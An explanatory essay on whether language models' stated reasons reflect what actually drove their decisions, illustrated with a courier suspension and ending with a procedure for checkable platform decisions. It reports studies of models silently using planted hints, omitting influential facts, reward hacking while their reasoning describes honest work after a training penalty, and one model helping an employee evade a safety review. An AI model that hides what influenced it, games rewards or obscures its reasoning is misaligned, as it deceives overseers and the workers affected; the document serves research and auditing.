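A reason can be faithful, meaning it influenced the decision in the way the agent says, without being convincing. For example, an agent deciding a fraud case might write "the courier was rude to support staff". That reason is faithful if the rudeness did influence the decision that way, even though rudeness isn't fraud. A plausible reason only has to sound convincing, whether or not it influenced the decision. Language models write plausible reasons easily because they learn from vast amounts of text in which people explain themselves.

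A model's real reason for recommending a penalty matters when the policy lets the decision-maker choose between a warning, a partial block and a suspension, because that reason then determines who gets the harsher penalty. If the rule leaves no choice, the platform can fairly argue that a courier whose conduct warrants a suspension has no complaint about what went on inside the model. The real reason also matters when a courier contests the decision, because a courier who disproves the stated reason will probably lose again before the same agent if something else drove the recommendation.

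### Testing a reason by changing the file

Nobody can look up the cause of a language model's output the way an engineer can recalculate a fraud score, so researchers change the input and check whether the output changes. If a stated reason is faithful, changing the fact it cites should change the outcome, and changing a fact the explanation leaves out should not.

Because a model can answer the same file differently each time, the comparison has to use rates. Suppose the agent recommends suspending the courier in 45 of 50 runs. Without the record of the phone being 350 metres away, it does so in 44, so the location had almost no effect, even if the notice cites it. When someone rewrites the courier's messages in fluent English without changing the facts, it does so in only 20. The language of the messages therefore had far more effect than the location, though the notice never mentions it.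 *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, warns against treating a single run as proof either way, because both the answers and the explanations vary between runs.

The test can mislead when either of two facts would have been enough to produce the decision. If the complaints alone or the location alone would have led to a suspension, removing just one won't change the decision, even though both were real reasons. The tester then has to remove both together.

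Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the idea into a score. For each fact in a question, they measure how far the model's answers shift when the fact changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With two possible outcomes, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), where p is the suspension rate on the original file and q is the rate on the altered one. In the invented example, the effect is about 0.75 for the courier's English and 0.002 for the location.

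They then count how often the model's explanations cite each fact, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence. A score near 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative score means the explanations tend to cite less influential facts more often.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model produces text one short piece at a time, calculating each piece from everything before it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers have trained reasoning models to do this at length. The reasoning can influence the answer because it becomes part of the input. But the file is still part of the input, so the courier's English in the chat can influence an agent's answer directly, even if the written reasoning mentions only the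 complaints.

Researchers can check whether a model's stated reasoning contributes to its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

An explanation requested after a decision can't have influenced it. The model has to produce a text that fits both the file and the decision. Within the same session, it may still draw on some of the internal calculations behind the decision. In a new session, or if a different model writes the notice, only the file and the decision are available, so the explanation is a guess that any outsider with the same information could make.

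Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that models' accuracy changes when they have to explain their predictions. An auditor who adds "explain your decision" to the agent's instructions may therefore be testing a slightly different agent from the one that suspended the courier.

### Experiments with hidden cues

In the first well-known experiments, researchers planted a cue in the question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used cues such as a suggested answer. One task asked models to choose between two people on very little evidence, such as what each was doing at the time. According to Matton and colleagues, the models could use this evidence to rationalise choices that actually followed a social bias.

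Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a sentence about skills and character. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. It cited skills and traits in 85% of its explanations and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. It now often cited age as an advantage and still never mentioned gender.

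Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models and found that they also often used a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint in the question, even though the hint had affected its answer.

Reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers more often than their predecessors do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the cue influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. R1 still left out the cue's influence in about two cases out of five.

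Models also seem to mention some kinds of cue more than others. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints, and that the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This pattern could easily mislead a platform, because its agent might flag every suspicious instruction in a file without mentioning a colleague's note, "probably keeping the food", that it had treated as helpful.

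Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which counters the objection that researchers designed hint tests to elicit it. For example, a model may answer "yes" to two contradictory questions and give a different line of reasoning for each. Another objection is that such hints rarely mislead newer models, so the tests are becoming less informative about them.

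### What explanations leave out

Matton and colleagues also looked for patterns in what explanations omit. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. The three models scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62 for faithfulness on the bias questions, and 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 on the medical questions. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the bias questions), so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

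One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations always discussed the men's tasks and never their wealth. Yet changing their wealth had a large effect on its answers (0.64), while changing their tasks had hardly any (0.03). When the information about wealth was removed, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help.

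The mention of wealth had made the model more careful, probably because its developers trained it to avoid stereotypes. But the explanation gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason for the answer. So even a desirable influence can go unmentioned. An agent might treat a courier more leniently because the file mentions a disability, but write only that the evidence was weak. Another courier with the same evidence and no such mention would have no way to know why the outcomes differed.

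Language models can also leave out influential facts when the subject isn't sensitive. In a medical question about a teenager who had collapsed during sports practice, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers the most. Its explanations never mentioned this, but always mentioned the vital signs, which had much less effect.

An agent can also depart from a document while its reasoning looks responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source text when the task requires it. For what the paper calls opposing sources, 65.1% of Claude's reasoning chains contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by an output unfaithful to it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases.

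Claude's reasoning may well have described the cause correctly, but a reader who doesn't know the original task would see only sensible caution. If a platform tells an agent to summarise a courier's reply, and the agent judges the reply untrue and softens it, a reviewer needs both the instruction and the full reply to notice the change.

### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

A platform might simply ask its agent what would have led to a different decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how well seven models answer this kind of question.

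The researchers used three small prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease. In the income task, for instance, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew where the model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a profile so that it would have given the opposite answer, and submitted the altered profile in a new session.

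With no further condition set, the alterations in the income task worked 97% of the time, but they were much larger than necessary. To get a house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. The equivalent for the courier would be "you would have kept your account with no complaints, perfect location data and ten years of service", which is true but wouldn't help the courier.

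When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate in the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time. If such a model told a courier that "one complaint fewer would have been enough," the claim would be false more often than not, and the courier might spend weeks disproving one complaint without changing the decision.

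Random variation doesn't explain much of this. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91% of the failed alterations failed under every wording. A better explanation is that the models weren't trying to predict their own behaviour. In the 30 reasoning chains that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about the decision as if another model had made it. Explicitly telling it to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagree with their own explanations of this kind.

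The models in both papers are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a platform doesn't need to rely on the model's guess, since it can run the agent again without the complaint.

### Results on newer models

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. One of the seven tasks was to predict from a short profile whether an employee would soon leave the company. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer the second case, with and without the explanation. An explanation that gives the model's real criteria should make the prediction easier.

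The score is the share of the remaining errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation scores 30%, because it adds 6 of the 20 possible points. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. They helped least with moral dilemmas (6% on average) and most with predicting diabetes (43%). Scores fall short of 100% partly because some models answer inconsistently, and no explanation can predict random variation. Qwen3-32B scored 36% out of a possible 78%.

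In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even a clear and sensible explanation from a strong model can therefore lead people to a wrong prediction about a similar case. Because the test measures only such predictions, these rates don't show how many of the models' notices to couriers would be false.

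In one example, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Nobody could have found fault with the first explanation just by reading it. An agent managing couriers could likewise write "we apply the lighter penalty when the evidence is balanced" but do so for only some of them. Each courier sees only their own notice, so none of them could discover the pattern alone.

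Social bias wasn't the usual source of misleading explanations. In the income task, such explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty explaining how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

A tougher test would use hundreds of behaviours from ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects thousands of them. An investigating model flags an odd response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a small program in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 runs, so the misleading names had caused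 it.

In another case, a model helped an employee evade a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Many platforms would put a line like this about tone in an agent's instructions, but few would think to list it as a ground for suspension. In reasoning models, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose cause a reader couldn't easily predict even from the written reasoning.

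Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that a platform might use instead of relying on a model's stated reasons. The tools translate the model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour. Their output often included both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

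### Whether models have any self-knowledge

Introspection here means a model can report something about its own workings that an outsider couldn't infer from its inputs and outputs. Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. If models have no special access to their own workings, the substitute should be as useful as the original.

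For every model family, explanations from other families were slightly less useful than the models' own. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the remaining errors, while explanations from other families removed 31.7%. The gap was 1.7 points for the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning, and this suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from access to earlier reasoning. The models therefore seem to have some self-knowledge, but for GPT-5, other families' explanations still removed nearly nine-tenths as many errors as the models' own.

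Training may bring a model's stated reasons closer to its real ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially, including on types of prompt they hadn't trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to a notice sent to a courier, gave weaker and mixed results. Good results on tests with planted hints may not carry over to other questions. The same paper cites work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions.

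### Penalising what a model writes

A platform that dislikes its agent's reasons can train the agent to write better ones. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what can go wrong. It gives the example of a training run that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task.

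Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions, but words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

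This was a small run that Google analysed afterwards, and no part of it went into a released model. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

A penalty that doesn't target particular words can apparently have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models with a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve them. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's answers, makes the model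 less likely to mention what influenced it.

Suppose a platform's lawyers object to draft notices that mention a courier's anxiety or poor English, and engineers train the agent until such phrases disappear. The agent may have stopped using this information, or it may only have stopped mentioning it. The training would reward both equally, because it scores only the text. In the EU the second outcome would be worse than the original problem, because the agent could still be breaching the directive's ban on processing emotional data, and the platform would have removed the evidence that is easiest to find.

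Google has responded by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and platforms would do well to do the same. They can still require polite notices by having a person or another model edit them, while keeping the original reasoning in the decision record. If engineers want the agent to ignore a courier's English, they should reward it for making the same decision when only the English changes.

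In a 2026 paper, Mayne and colleagues compared successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training.

### When written reasoning is informative

Platforms should still keep and consult an agent's reasoning. The favourable results in the 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues also held when they used the reasoning chains instead of the explanations that users see. A reviewer who reads the reasoning will often find a real error, such as a wrong date or a misread message.

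Written reasoning is most reliable when the model can't do the task without it. A person who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results, and those results show how they got the answer. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue that a model likewise has difficulty keeping important steps out of the text when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning.

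This helps with only part of the courier's case. An agent that has to match the times of three deliveries with a location log, two street entrances and a chat may well need to write out the steps, and a reviewer can follow them. But given a five-line summary, a capable model can decide whether to suspend the courier without writing out any steps, so its paragraph of reasoning may add nothing to the decision. Unfortunately, deciding from a summary is also cheaper, which gives platforms a reason to prefer it.

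### People misreport their reasons too

A platform could fairly point out that human managers don't know their own reasons either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

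In a study of choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give a participant the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

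Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people's accounts of their own reasons resemble an outside observer's guesses, because both rely on common beliefs about what usually influences people. Models have only a small advantage over outside explainers, which suggests that they are similar to people in this respect. A human manager's explanation to a courier would therefore not necessarily have been more faithful. If the agent reacted to clumsy English, a tired manager might have done the same and blamed the complaints just as sincerely.

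A platform can test a model's stated reasons by rerunning the model on an altered file, so the comparison with human managers doesn't excuse sending those reasons out untested. A manager who has already judged the courier can't forget the case and judge it again without the third complaint. Researchers can give matched files to two groups of managers, but this shows an average tendency, not why one manager suspended one courier.

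An investigation of a model by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. That is little compared with the weeks of income a courier might lose. They note that, in practice, one could run the altered prompt instead of asking the model to predict the result. Gathering this evidence depends on the platform having kept a full decision record and access to the same model.

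A model's hidden influences can also affect more workers than a human manager's. A manager who dislikes clumsy English affects only the couriers they handle, and a colleague may not share the dislike. A model with the same tendency can apply it to every courier on the platform.

### What a model can tell a suspended courier

A model is a reasonable source for reasons that the courier can check without trusting it. The courier can look in the file for statements such as "the customer reported the third order missing at 19:42" and "your phone was 350 metres from the address", or for a quotation from the fraud policy. These statements can justify a suspension, whether or not they caused the model to recommend it, and the courier can answer them, in this case by pointing to the back gate.

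The courier should be more careful with statements about how much a factor mattered, such as "the location was the main factor". Current models' explanations contain some real information about this, so the statement can serve as a lead, but it becomes evidence only once the platform has changed the location record and seen the recommendation change. The same is true of claims like "with two complaints you would have kept your account", which the older models in the 2025 tests usually got wrong when they had to be precise.

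A model's explanation is least reliable when it states that something played no part in the decision. An unfaithful explanation would also contain a sentence like "Your language, health and union membership did not affect this decision", and researchers have most often found that explanations fail by leaving out factors that influenced the decision. Such a statement is almost no evidence on its own, but the platform can support it with tests or by showing that the model never received the information.

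If the courier asks why the agent ignored the back-gate message, the model may reply that it considered the message and found it unconvincing. It could write this even if the message never reached it. The log of documents that the agent opened would show whether the message was among them, and the platform should check the log before passing on the model's reply.

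## Writing reasons that a worker can check and answer

A platform can give a suspended courier usable reasons without asking the model to explain its behavior. It sets the rule in advance, asks the model only narrow questions about the evidence, applies the rule to the answers to determine the outcome, and writes the notice from the stored result. The courier can then check each step and respond to it.

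The theories of contestation behind this approach are about prediction software in general, including older scoring models. The experiments on language models come from fields such as medical billing, consumer complaints and computer security, so they apply to suspensions only by analogy.

### Why an explanation doesn't overturn a decision

In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on eight ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed 65 of the submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). Submitters treated an explanation as a necessary step, but a person must also learn that a decision exists and be able to reach someone who will review it. They gave little detail about what an explanation should include. Many wanted people to be able to dispute the decision rules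 and the part that humans played, as well as the output. On that view, the courier should be able to argue both that the three complaints are false and that three complaints in a fortnight are a poor test of fraud.

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) use earlier research to identify five features of a contestable system and six practices for building one. They want an explanation to justify the decision as well as describe how the software reached it. "Couriers with your pattern usually turn out to be fraudulent" may describe how a fraud score works, but it gives the courier no standard to argue about. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it.

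Henin and Le Métayer (2021) tried to build such standards into a program, Algocate, which produces evidence for and against a decision based on explicit norms. It needs a complete logical statement of those norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider this hard to put into practice. A platform could probably write down much of its fraud policy this way, but people would disagree about how to rank a customer's word against a courier's clean record.

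Freiesleben and colleagues instead define when a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. In the courier's case, let y be 1 if the courier kept the food and 0 if not. The platform can't observe y, so it estimates the probability that y is 1 from recorded facts and suspends the account if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ, here the fraud score's cut-off of 0.80.

| Decision | Definition | In the courier's case |
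|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Suspend only if the courier kept the food |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Suspend if the true facts x make the real probability of fraud higher than 0.80 |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Suspend if the model's estimate p̂, from the recorded facts x̃, is higher than 0.80 |

The actual decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). A decision can be contestable in one sense and not the other. For example, if 85% of couriers with three complaints and a 350-metre mismatch keep the food, suspending an innocent courier with that record is normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable.

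Common explanation methods establish neither kind of error. Suppose the courier learns that a distance of 340 metres instead of 350 would have saved the account, and everyone agrees that ten metres shouldn't matter. The model must then be wrong at one of the two distances, but the error may be at 340 metres, where it should also have flagged the account. LIME, which estimates whether each fact raises or lowers the score in similar cases, reveals even less. If it shows that completing more deliveries raises the fraud score, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere, but this courier's correct score could still be above 0.80. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts can reveal an error somewhere near the case, and give counterexamples in which the decision itself is correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding evidence of one is a weak ground for reversing a decision.

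They identify three kinds of evidence that are strong enough. One is a wrong fact in the file. For example, the phone may have recorded its position inaccurately, and the true distance was 30 metres. To find out whether the correction would change the result, the courier needs "what-if" access, a way to submit corrected values to the model and see what it returns.

The courier can also accept that the recorded facts look suspicious but argue that evidence the software never used, such as the back-gate message, should change the conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. A real language model might misread the message, so a person should read it too.

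The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the platform could have trained 20 fraud models from the same data, all about equally accurate, and 13 would suspend the courier while 7 would not. At least 7 of the 20 must be wrong, so a model picked at random from them has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. That is a good reason not to decide the case on one model's score alone, though it doesn't prove the courier innocent.

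All this assumes that the platform wants the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the two sides' interests conflict. Those interests will often conflict in platform work, because the platform holds the file and a wrong suspension harms the courier much more than the platform.

### Fixed steps from the evidence to the outcome

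Laws such as the GDPR provide for explanations, but Schmude (2025) points out that they don't translate them into requirements an engineer could implement. Published designs from other fields suggest a workable procedure.

The platform starts by writing the rule, before any case arises. Delivery platforms in Seattle must already give workers a policy explaining why they could lose their accounts, according to the city's Office of Labor Standards. Under a hypothetical rule 4.2, the platform suspends a courier if customers report three missing orders within fourteen days and the courier was more than 200 metres from the requested drop-off point when marking at least one of them as delivered.

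The platform then asks the model one factual question at a time, instead of asking whether to suspend the courier. For example, it asks whether the customer's message claims that the order never arrived, and where the customer asked for the meal to be delivered. The model must quote the words that support each answer. Ordinary software can count the days and measure the distances.

The closest published example is a system for checking medical bills, which Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) describe in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*. Software checks anything that depends only on structured data, such as whether a doctor billed for more blood samples than the fee catalogue allows. For each billed item, a language model then decides whether the treatment notes support it, contradict it or lack required information. An answer of "support"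 or "contradict" counts only if the model quotes a passage that the software finds word for word in the notes. If the quotation is missing or the model fails to answer, the system doesn't approve the bill.

The quotation check is necessary because models sometimes make up text. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract facts from court decisions, reports that the model occasionally invented text, particularly around special characters and unusual legal terms.

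For a suspension, the accusation takes the place of the billed item. The platform should need evidence for every part of the rule before it suspends a courier. If a document is missing, the platform should withhold the penalty and let the courier keep working. For example, if nobody has loaded the chat, the platform doesn't know where the customer wanted the meal, so it can't suspend the courier under the rule until someone finds the chat.

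Once the findings are complete, software applies the rule and a person confirms or rejects the outcome. If the model has quoted the back-gate message, the software measures the distance from the gate instead of the front door. The courier was standing close to the gate, so rule 4.2 doesn't apply. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system for legal rules that links each outcome to the clause behind it, so an auditor can trace the result back. In the design described in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), withdrawing a source also withdraws every finding based on it. If a customer later took back a complaint, the platform could reapply the rule to the remaining findings.

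The platform writes the statement of reasons from this record. It can use a template to insert the findings, quotations and rule. A model may translate the text or make it easier to read, but the platform should not ask it to explain the decision, because it might add reasons that played no part in it.

Finally, the platform stores the decision record. Alfrink and colleagues list the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules. For a language model, this means the evidence exactly as the model received it, the full prompt, the settings, the exact model version and the raw output. The record should also contain the findings, the version of the rule, the notice and any changes the human reviewer made.

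A model name such as "latest" isn't precise enough, because the developer can change which version it refers to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name and didn't log the version in its main runs, so it had to rely on a separate test from the same day. Developers also retire old versions. The platform can't rerun a case on a retired version, so it should carry out any tests while the version is still available.

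### Where the procedure falls short

The procedure makes decisions easier to check, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. Hölter and colleagues tested their design on 36 invented cases with four fairly small models. Two models were right more often with the design than when they judged the whole bill at once, and the other two were right less often. Across all four models, wrongly approved bills fell from 16 to 6, but a single model accounted for nine of the ten fewer errors.

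The quotation check also rejected 19 correct answers, out of 21 that it blocked across two versions of the design. In one case, according to the notes, the doctor had not carried out an examination. The model correctly found that this contradicted the bill but did not quote the sentence, so the system recorded that it couldn't evaluate the case. If this happened with the courier's file, a person would have to look at it, which is a much better outcome than a wrong suspension.

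A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the file. "350 metres from the address" may be an exact quotation from the location log without showing whether the customer got the meal.

Bias can also enter through the findings. If the platform asks whether the courier "gave a credible explanation", the model may react to how the courier writes. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education and social class. Three systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Complaints in styles that suggested older, college-educated or better-off writers received slightly more generous remedies, although the share receiving money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. The systems gave direct verdicts, so the experiment doesn't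 show whether asking narrow factual questions would reduce the effect.

If a platform tries to remove the problem by rewriting every courier's reply in the same plain style, the reviewer should still always have the courier's original words. When Priest rewrote complaints this way, GPT-4o-mini's education gap shrank by 94% and its class gap by 87%, but two of another system's gaps reversed direction. Rewriting can also change the facts. At least one of two checking models flagged a significant factual change in 6.5% of the rewritten complaints.

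Some rules need judgment. If a policy prohibits "threatening behaviour towards customers", a model can find and quote the relevant messages, but a person should decide whether they amount to a threat and write down why. *Hybrid AI Patterns* likewise recommends this kind of design only when people can write the decision as rules. Fixed numbers can also produce unreasonable results. A courier who hands over a meal at the entrance to a large housing estate may be 210 metres from the customer's door, so the person who confirms the outcome must be able to make an exception to rule 4.2.

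A platform could also follow the procedure in form only, by having the model generate the finding that "the courier acted suspiciously", which is a verdict presented as a fact. A proper finding is one the courier could disprove, for example with a message, a location record or a witness.

### A bad notice and a good one

Suppose the platform follows the procedure but measures every distance from the street address, because nobody asked the model to identify where the customer wanted the meal delivered. Rule 4.2 then leads to a mistaken suspension. A good notice should let the courier find this mistake, though it can't prevent it.

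A bad notice might read: "We detected irregular activity on your account. After a careful review, we have restricted your access under our Community Guidelines. Contact support if you have questions." The table compares it with a better one.

| Item | Bad notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|
| Act alleged | "Irregular activity" | We suspect that you kept three meals and marked them as delivered. |
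| Dates | None | Orders on 3 May at 12:50, 9 May at 20:05 and 14 May at 19:15. |
| Evidence | "A careful review" | Three customer reports, attached. On 14 May your phone was 350 metres from the street address when you marked the order as delivered. We have no usable location for the other two orders. We did not read your chats with the customers. |
| Rule | "Community Guidelines" | Fraud policy, rule 4.2: three reports of missing orders within 14 days, at least one of them marked as delivered more than 200 metres from where the customer wanted it. |
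| Weight | None | The rule requires all three reports and the distance. It does not use your rating, refused orders or older complaints. |
| Consequence | "Restricted your access" | You cannot receive any orders from 14 May at 21:00 until we finish our review, on 28 May at the latest. We will pay you for completed orders as usual. |
| What would change the result | None | We will reopen your account if one of the reports is wrong, or if the customer on 14 May wanted the meal somewhere else. |
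| How and by when to reply | "Contact support" | Reply in the app or call the contact person named here. A person will answer within 14 days. Please reply before 14 November, when we delete the location records. |

The sentence about the chats is the most useful to this courier. It shows that the platform never saw the back-gate message, so the courier can send a screenshot instead of arguing about how the agent interpreted it. The part about weight is more trustworthy than a model's assurance that something "did not affect the decision", because anyone can read rule 4.2 and confirm that it doesn't mention ratings. But that part covers only the rule, and a courier's rating could still influence a finding if the model had seen it. The platform can prevent this by giving the model only the documents it needs for each question.

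Seattle's law on delivery workers already requires much of this. According to Mondaq's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers Take Effect on January 1, 2025*, a deactivation notice must include the policy the worker violated, the effective date, the company's records and how to challenge the decision. The notice must also describe steps the worker can take to remedy the deactivation, so it covers recourse as well as contestation.

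The exact wording on records could affect what evidence a worker sees. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance SMC 8.40 Notice of Rights*, the company should provide all records it "relied on and considered". Uber's *Seattle deactivations notice of rights* mentions only the records that Uber "relied upon". If an agent read the back-gate message and dismissed it, the platform considered the message but could argue that it didn't rely on it. Under Uber's wording, the courier might never learn that the platform had the best evidence in the courier's favour.

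### What the platform may leave out

A customer who reports harassment may have good reason to fear the worker, who often knows where the customer lives. The platform can withhold the customer's name and contact details, and paraphrase remarks that would identify them. It usually has to give the time and place, because the worker can't answer without them. Someone who made 300 deliveries in March can't tell which one "a customer reported aggressive behaviour in March" refers to. If the notice describes shouting at a customer's door on the evening of 12 March, the worker can check where they were, look for messages or name a witness.

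After removing information from a complaint, the platform can ask whether an innocent worker could still answer the accusation from what remains. If not, the platform has removed too much. It should also mark each removal and record the reason, so that a reviewer can compare the notice with the full complaint.

The details that an innocent worker needs sometimes also identify the customer. Alfrink and colleagues suggest giving trusted third parties the information that a company has a legitimate reason to keep secret, including when someone contests an individual decision. In a harassment case, the third party could read the full complaint, interview the customer and put the worker's questions to them. The platform must still tell the worker the substance of the accusation and the rule they are accused of breaking. If the platform can't disclose even that much, it may be justified in blocking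 the account briefly while the third party investigates, but not in closing it permanently.

In fraud cases, the platform wants to protect its detection methods rather than a person. It can reasonably withhold the hundreds of measurements behind a fraud score and its techniques for spotting fake locations, but it should still disclose the rule and every fact about the worker that it relied on.

It is harder to decide whether to disclose exact limits. A dishonest courier who knows that three complaints in fourteen days can lead to a suspension could stop after two. The platform could write "repeated reports within a short period" instead, but then an honest courier wouldn't know that disproving one report would be enough to overturn the suspension. Telling the courier this separately would reveal most of the limit anyway. When a limit is as easy to guess as three complaints, publishing it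 seems better.

What-if access creates a similar risk, because someone who can submit unlimited variations could work out how to avoid detection. Freiesleben and colleagues propose access to only a limited set of relevant inputs. A platform could restrict access further by letting workers test only corrections to facts in their own files.

### Testing a stated reason before sending it

Platforms that still let an agent recommend a suspension directly from the whole file should test the reason it gives. Suppose the draft notice cites only the 350-metre mismatch, but the courier's history also contains two complaints from the previous year. The platform runs the same model version with the same prompt 50 times on each of three versions of the file. The figures in this example are invented.

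| File | Runs that recommend suspension | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Without the location mismatch | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Without the two old complaints | 12 of 50 | 24% |

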